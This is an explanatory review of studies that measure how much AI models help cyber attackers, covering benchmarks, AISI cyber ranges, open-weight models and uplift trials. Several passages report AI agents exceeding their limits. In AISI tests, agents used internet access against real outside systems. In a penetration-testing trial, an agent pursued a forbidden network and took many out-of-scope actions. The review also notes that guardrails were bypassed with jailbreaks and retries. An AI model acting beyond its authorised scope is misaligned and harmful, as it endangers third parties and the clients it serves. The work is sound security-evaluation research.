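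The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company, which required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's stated range, and multiplying the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a range of possible annual losses.

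The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but their disagreement about the probabilities of individual steps stayed about the same. Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. An expert far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38 and was 0.08 for one expert. Another expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a value with AI that was a third of it.

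The team compared people's estimates with those of the simulated experts on the small-company scenario. The simulated estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average for the probabilities of steps, but up to 70 per cent lower for quantities. Such gaps compound when factors are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about eleven times smaller. In some comparisons, the human estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The team acknowledges that its totals for the other eight scenarios, which are based on simulated experts' estimates, may be too low.

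In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm was lower with the best AI of 2025 than with none. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the drop occurred because they often narrowed their ranges, which lowers the average when a few attacks cost far more than the rest. For example, if an attack usually costs 1 million dollars but costs 100 million in one case out of 50, the average is about 3 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around 1 million reduces that average by two-thirds, even without believing that AI makes attackers less effective.

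The team left new defences out of its calculations and assumed that attackers could get around every guardrail. Both choices tend to raise the estimates. The team called its figures illustrative and advised against using them directly for decisions.

### Newer estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) rejected Cybench, one of the two tests, as an indicator because the best models already scored about 93 per cent on it. The SaferAI team said in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post and discussion about the nine scenarios, that it was working on adding cyber ranges, incident records and other evidence.

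Anterola and colleagues applied the same basic formula to newer models. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculated that this would rise by $67.9 billion a year if the public could freely use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They present the result as an illustration and state that they chose the inputs themselves. The starting estimate alone could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the increase between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

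About 73 per cent of the increase came from phishing and other common crime by less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues point out that this share reflects how they divided the starting figure, so it isn't an independent finding. For more skilled criminals, they set the chance of success at 60 per cent because Mythos Preview had by then completed six of ten attempts on the cyber range "The Last Ones". That is probably too high for attacks on real companies, because the range has no defenders and skips the break-in.

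Under this calculation, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if defensive AI offset half of the extra common crime, and to about $18 billion if it offset all of it.

A different approach is to judge whether the risk is higher than society should accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram includes defences, which the SaferAI team left out. However, a standard Bayesian network can't represent a cycle in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

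### An official judgement in words

Governments often publish their conclusions without the calculations behind them. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre released in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, published research and industry knowledge. It says that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. The most significant development is "highly likely" to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" up to 2027.

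In the near term, the assessment expects only highly capable states to use the full potential of AI in advanced operations. It considers skilled criminals highly likely to find ways around guardrails and sell AI tools as a service, which will help novices improve "from a low base".

The wording is more disciplined than that of most surveys, because each term corresponds to a range of likelihoods on a standard government scale. But the NCSC doesn't give a specific probability for any judgement or say how many more attacks it expects, so its forecast of more frequent attacks would be correct whether they rose by 1 per cent or tenfold. Readers who disagree with "unlikely" also can't tell which step the NCSC thought would stop an automated attack. Mythos Preview's cyber range results later weakened the "unlikely" judgement and the similar one by Bengio and colleagues, though the NCSC had warned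 that "technical surprise is likely".

### Whether the figures mislead

A figure such as 67.9 billion dollars looks like a measurement, even when the modelers say that they chose the inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts shared this concern. Breaking an attack into more steps can give a false sense of accuracy when there is little data about any one step. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic AI-assisted attacks.

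Errors in the factors multiply. In the worked example, suppose that each of the four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors are in the same direction, the true harm could be 81 times larger or smaller than 9 million dollars. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a comparable range is about nine times in either direction. Most current risk models assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, though a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the relationship between every pair of factors would take a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

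In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter named Fabien argued that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Their estimate could then allow for attackers rushing into a profitable type of crime and companies improving their defences if losses mount, both of which a fixed multiplication leaves out. Fabien also argued that if experts agree about each step but not about the total, they must disagree with the model itself, and its result hides that disagreement.

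The SaferAI team replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts who estimate a total may be imagining quite different attacks. Writing down the steps shows where the experts differ. The team cites as precedent a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors that multiplied the probabilities of component failures. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events.

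The reply makes a convincing case for publishing the steps, because a reader who thinks Anterola and colleagues underestimate defenders can change one number and recalculate. Nobody outside the NCSC can do that with its assessment. But the reply doesn't show that the totals are accurate, and Fabien's point about reactions is serious, because the omitted reactions could change the result more than any listed step. Rankings are safer to use than dollar amounts, since two models' estimates of total losses may differ tenfold even when both rank the same defence as preventing the most harm.

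Researchers could also check the two approaches against each other by having one group of experts estimate total losses directly and another work through the steps. The SaferAI team said it would like to try this but had so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

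## Tests of models working alone

Both the SaferAI team and Anterola and colleagues based some of their estimates on tests in which a model works without a human operator. The tester sets a task and a budget, starts the model and checks the result, so no user's skill affects the score. These tests measure capability, as did RAND's tests that gave its hacking challenges to agents. Testers have repeatedly had to make the tasks harder because models kept reaching the top scores on the old ones.

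### Questions and hidden flags

The simplest tests are lists of questions with known answers. For example, a model might have to choose which of four commands shows the open connections on a server. These tests are easy to run, but they leave out most of the work of hacking, such as running the command, reading an unexpected error message and trying something else. NL2Bash is slightly more practical because the model has to turn a plain-English instruction into a command, but each task still ends after one step.

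In a capture-the-flag task, the model works as an agent and must retrieve the flag through a command line. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 short tasks at four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, while the hardest, at expert level, typically require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time. However, a capture-the-flag player can assume that a way in exists and does not face an opponent.

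Scores also depend on how many attempts count. AISI averages over single attempts, while OpenAI gives a model credit for a CTF task if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 10 per cent by AISI's rule and 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²) by OpenAI's. OpenAI's rule is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and AISI's when the attacker gets a single chance before the defenders react.

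### Flaws from real software

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Three recent cyber benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of invented puzzles. The research organisation Epoch AI sets out the benchmarks' rules in an appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the model is given | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | An input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one |
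| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with standard protections on | Up to 16 points for increasing control of the program, with all 16 for running any code the attacker likes |
| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system's core and ordinary programs, with standard protections off | Running any code the attacker likes, which the model proves by reading a secret string |

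All three tests give the model a description of the flaw, so they don't measure whether it can find one. They also don't measure whether it can get the exploit to a victim. Causing a crash in CyberGym is far short of breaking into a system, and ExploitGym switches off protections that a real attacker would usually have to defeat. A model that gets full marks on ExploitBench has control only inside the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get out.

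The highest possible score on these tests is often below 100 per cent. Epoch AI found that about 5 per cent of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow an attacker to run code. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model of that name scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. If that is a share of all 898 flaws, the model exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

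GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. The model may also have seen published accounts of the older ones during training, in which case its perfect score partly reflects memory.

Some tests require the model to find the flaw itself. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of the "Medium" and 39 per cent of the "Hard". Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on "Hard" than on "Medium", so the labels do not reliably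 show how difficult a challenge is for a model.

### A simulated corporate network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four parts of a simulated company network. A model can process up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text) in each attempt. AISI records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it achieves a full takeover, to distinguish a model that stops near the end from one that stops at the beginning.

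In the April test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved at a different stage of development), which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally able versions would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

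Cooling Tower tests whether a model can attack the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so the result did not show whether it could attack the control systems. The failure therefore should not have reassured people who run power stations or factories.

### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. If a model solves 80 per cent of the tasks that take an expert one hour and 50 per cent of those that take four hours, its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour and its 50 per cent time horizon is four hours.

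AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to make results for old and new models comparable. It fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of about 5.9.

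AISI attributes the change to faster progress. The February figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. The starting date can change such an estimate a great deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

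Leaving out any one model moves AISI's estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived for programming tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit research group. However, the studies measured many of the same models, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence for the estimate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in the same month, then performed too well for AISI's tasks to measure their horizons. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Because measuring a model's horizon requires tasks long enough for it to fail, AISI could tell that both models had exceeded the 4.7-month trend, but not by how much or whether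 the trend had become steeper.

### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

Epoch AI tried to get around the limits of single tests by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It adapted its general index of AI capabilities, which assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer fits these values to all the published scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks if other models' results link those benchmarks.

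The curve also explains why scores saturate. When a = 1, raising a model's capability from D to D + 2 lifts its expected score from 50 to 88 per cent. The same increase from D + 4 lifts the score only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, a gain that is easy to mistake for noise.

Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. There is good evidence that both models beat the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The index mostly reflects skill at building exploits, and Epoch AI considered the evidence about finding flaws less clear.

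Before Epoch AI published the index in June 2026, observers disagreed about how GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* concluded from AISI's results that they were equal. GPT-5.5 was already on general release, so a tie made Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview look unnecessary. Others thought Mythos Preview was well ahead.

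The two sides disagreed partly because they were describing different versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version and half as many as the later one. Anthropic had given the later version to selected organisations, so it was more relevant to the dispute.

Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the models were nearly saturated, which further hid the difference between them. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on both Cybench and CyberGym. The gap became much clearer with ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which still had room for higher scores.

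### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range had stronger security controls and no planted route.

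GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding 12 times out of 12 is a far stronger result than 3 in 10, but it doesn't prove near-perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 attempts.

The most quoted figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, also gives the medians, which were 15.4 hours and 168 dollars, compared with 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those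 months building the test, so the comparison is not between AI and human attackers.

The models got in by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and by building or repairing their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its ranges before. This behavior weakens the view that models only repeat known techniques.

A configuration mistake made the attack easier than AISI intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

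Other tests show that the Astra models still have limits. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded 27 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 29 per cent.

### Missing defenders and working guardrails

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The Last Ones had neither, and a model could set off alarms there without penalty. The missing defences could make a large difference in a long attack. If, hypothetically, defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would finish only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). With a 1 per cent chance at each step, the attacker would finish 72 per cent of the time.

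A model that had to avoid detection might move more slowly or skip steps that are easy to detect. A test without defenders can't show how well it would do this. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and that it was planning tests with active monitoring and people or tools that respond during the attack.

Planted flaws also help the attacker, because a player who knows that a route exists can keep looking until the budget runs out. A real intruder may spend days on a network that has no usable flaw. Zero Energy removed this advantage, so its result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones.

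AISI also tested the Astra models without the cyber guardrails that restrict members of the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past guardrails, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers higher risk. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers had earlier taken six hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5. Tests without guardrails are therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker might obtain, but they overstate what an ordinary user gets.

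### Budgets and tools that hide ability

Tests can also make models look weaker than they are, because a model may fail due to too little computing power or poor supporting software rather than a lack of skill. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, so it is stronger grounds for concern than a failure is for reassurance.

AISI's time horizons are deliberately low. The limit of 2.5 million tokens and the simple software that connects the model to its tools both reduce success rates. Without the limit, the rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. On The Last Ones, the models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, which a ransomware group could easily afford. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may also understate its ability, since AISI notes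 that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

Real attackers can also use the internet to look things up and download tools, so AISI used to give agents internet access in its tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of runs used that access to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work with tighter controls. The models that attacked Zero Energy in November had no internet access, so the tests have become safer but a little less like real attacks.

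### Models that anyone can download

A company can restrict access to a model only while it keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) secret. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately, remove its guardrails and share copies, and nobody can recall it. Researchers measure how far these open-weight models lag behind closed models by finding an older closed model with similar scores and comparing the release dates.

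In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

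Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison in October 2026 using Epoch AI's index, and found that the best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model but a less capable one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

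*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the period after a security fix for the Firefox browser is published but before it reaches users' computers. The published fix reveals where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits would have required only one click from a victim.

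Because of this lag, restricting access to a model offers reassurance only until open-weight models catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had already made the dispute about who should be allowed to use Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, because GLM-5.2 matched only models released before Mythos Preview. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

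AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security measures, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

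Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders those months to find and fix flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability will arrive between March and June 2027.

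## Trials that compare people with and without a model

The models that took over AISI's simulated networks worked alone. Many attackers who use AI still direct the attack themselves, so it also matters how much a model improves their performance.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Measuring it requires comparing how people perform with a model and with those tools alone. Suppose 50 out of 100 beginners break into a practice network with help from a chatbot. The chatbot made little difference if 45 of them would have succeeded with a search engine, but a large one if only 5 would have.

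People can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually compare a group that has a model with a control group that doesn't. In a randomised trial, they decide by chance who gets the model, so the groups are alike on average in skill, patience and anything else that might affect the result. The control group's results therefore show roughly how the other group would have done without the model.

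If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it, then:

uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

The ratio becomes unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds unaided, and it has no value at all if nobody in the control group succeeds.

Both figures depend on what the control group is allowed to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies in security, biology and other fields. Some control groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts. The same model would probably show less uplift when compared with a control group that could consult experts.

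People in the control group can also cheat, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If a model raises the success rate from 32 to 50 per cent and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 35.6 per cent and the measured uplift falls from 18 percentage points to 14.4.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, according to a review on the site PREreview. Testing the AI alone shows whether the person contributes anything.

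### Early experiments with volunteers

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with different levels of hacking experience played cyber war games with help from either ChatGPT or search engines.

Meta ran a larger study before releasing Llama 3 405B in July 2024, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using Llama as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine.

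With Llama, the non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant. One experienced volunteer wrote that the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges. None of the non-experts finished every phase of a challenge.

Comparing each volunteer's results with and without Llama removes differences in skill between volunteers, but everyone used the model second, so practice from the first hour could have made Llama look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues also noted that some volunteers had less time in the second stage because they had meetings, and that some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. Those problems could have made Llama look less helpful. Having half the volunteers start with the model would have largely cancelled out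 the effects of order.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

RAND avoided order effects by giving AI to only half of its participants. AISI commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues tested 157 people, from novices to technical participants, some with a security background.

The AI group could use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Members of this group used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, with challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

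On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The figures cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who did. If it enabled some slower people to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate how much AI speeds up any given person.

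AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. This uplift could increase the number of people who keep trying to attack systems, even if each attempt is only slightly more likely to work. RAND therefore advised companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Some of the motivation may have come simply from knowing that help was available. In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a dummy pill, but they can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot. According to Paskov and colleagues, the expectations this creates are a source of error when measuring the model's technical ability, but may be a realistic part of the effect when studying what people do with it.

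Half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 people) met refusals, and 40 per cent of those (roughly 16) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial is therefore a fair test of what an ordinary novice got from these products in 2025. It probably understates what someone could get by bypassing the guardrails or using an open-weight model that has none.

Guardrails can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while planning a cybersecurity study, the team noticed that nominally the same model had started to refuse more requests. Participants who start in different months may then get different help from a model with the same name.

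### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. A result can miss that standard because the model doesn't help or because the trial had too few participants.

Suppose 40 novices work with AI and 40 without, which is about what 157 people would provide if half were novices. Suppose also that 50 per cent of the AI group and 32 per cent of the control group finish the easiest chain. These rates are invented, but they match the 18-point uplift that RAND reported. The 95 per cent margin of error is approximately:

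1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 40 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 40) = 0.21

The estimated uplift is then 18 points, plus or minus 21. That range, from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39, includes zero, so the result would not be statistically significant. It should not be reported as evidence that AI doesn't help novices, because a trial of this size would detect a true uplift of 18 points only about four times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take about 113 novices in each group.

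The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain. If all four groups had about 40 members, the 13-point difference between the novices' uplift and the technical participants' uplift would have a margin of error of about 30 points. RAND rightly calls its evidence for this pattern limited.

For the harder chains, a small trial could miss a large effect. Suppose AI raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 100. This fiftyfold increase would be very serious if thousands of people attempted such attacks. But a trial with 40 people in each group would produce, on average, two successes with AI and almost none without, far too few to distinguish from chance.

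Nevertheless, nearly everyone with AI failed the harder chains, which is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable typical novices to complete attacks of that difficulty in eight hours.

### The same challenges with agents

That reassurance was out of date within about three months of the trial's end. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With prompts that didn't draw on any real security knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total.

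In the retest, Claude Code did the work that participants with chatbots had to do themselves, so the retest doesn't show that the trial was wrong about 2025.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent could raise novices' success rate on a hard chain by nearly 100 percentage points, if almost no novice finishes unaided and the agent finishes every time. However, RAND's researchers knew how to install Claude Code and recognise when it was stuck, which some novices might not. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still intimidate non-technical users, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

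In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The time and cost of that run therefore don't reflect the model's ability on an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues also warned, based on this case, that if a company only partly repairs its systems after a break-in, an agent may be able to use what the earlier attacker left behind.

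They went further and concluded that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. The retest supports this for writing and running exploits. "Script kiddies", attackers who depend on ready-made code, used to need a more skilled programmer to supply it, but an agent can now write it on request. The evidence is weaker for whole attacks on real companies, because the challenges had no active defenders. RAND called for tests with people who can detect and counter the attacker.

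### Experienced testers with an agent

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published the controlled trial that accompanied their survey of penetration testers. They recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Comparing people of similar skill reduces the influence of chance.

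Each group had three participants with extensive real-world experience, ten with sustained independent experience, six with established hands-on experience and one who had only done some practical projects.

Participants had eight hours to attack a simulated company network. Only its outer zone was reachable from the internet, so they had to break into a machine there before they could reach the office, operations and core networks behind it. They started with one address and were told which targets they were authorised to attack. Yu and colleagues recorded their screens throughout.

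Experts checked every reported finding against the evidence and scored it from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine or its main function. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human partner.

| Result | People with the agent | People without a model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
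| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | Not applicable |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |
| Went outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The mean score was about 2.5 times as high with the agent, and the median 4.3 times as high. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both the higher score and more findings. If the agent made no difference, one side would come out ahead in at least 18 pairs in only about one in 2,500 trials. The effect was large and consistent enough to give a clear result in a small trial.

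The share of participants who reached internal machines was 50 percentage points higher with the agent. If we ignore the pairing, the margin of error is about 26 points, so even the low end of the range is a substantial uplift. Participants who got inside reached about the same number of machines on average, 7.8 with the agent and 8.0 without. This suggests the agent helped mainly with the bottleneck of getting in. But only three people got in unaided, and they were probably among the strongest in their group, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the agent helped afterwards.

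The highest individual score in the trial, 158, came from an evidently very skilled person working without a model. The best participant with a model scored 135. It is unknown how the top scorer would have done with the agent.

The agent also made participants' attacks more alike. Of the 13 assisted participants who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two unaided participants got in through a network gateway, which no assisted participant did. If attackers who use the same model tend to take the same route, defenders could block many of them by closing that route, at least until the agent found another.

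The assisted group submitted many more mistaken or duplicate findings than the unaided group, largely because it submitted more findings overall. Experts rejected 25.5 per cent of its 411 candidate findings and about 19 per cent of the unaided group's 139.

Assisted participants took 505 actions outside the authorised scope, while unaided participants took 8. Four assisted participants accounted for 87 per cent of the 505, but even without those four and their matched partners, 11 of 16 assisted participants went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 unaided ones. In one case the agent proposed a forbidden network as a target, the participant selected it, and the agent carried on even after it had detected that the network wasn't on the original list. Out-of-scope actions are a hazard for a company paying for a test, whatever the tester finds.

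### What the person added

The agent alone scored higher than the average assisted participant but never reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that getting deeper into the network remains difficult without a person. They describe the agent continuing to work on one web application. A participant who had also got stuck on that application directed the model to another, which led to the internal network.

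One failed run by the agent alone is weak evidence that it does worse than the assisted participants, since seven of those 20 also failed to get inside. If the agent's chance of getting in alone were the same 65 per cent, it would still fail 35 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues would need to repeat the solo run many times to show that it does worse.

Some other evidence suggests that human direction matters. Of two participants whose agents each processed about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Across the assisted group, people who intervened more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. But this could partly be because an attack that is going well gives a person more decisions to make.

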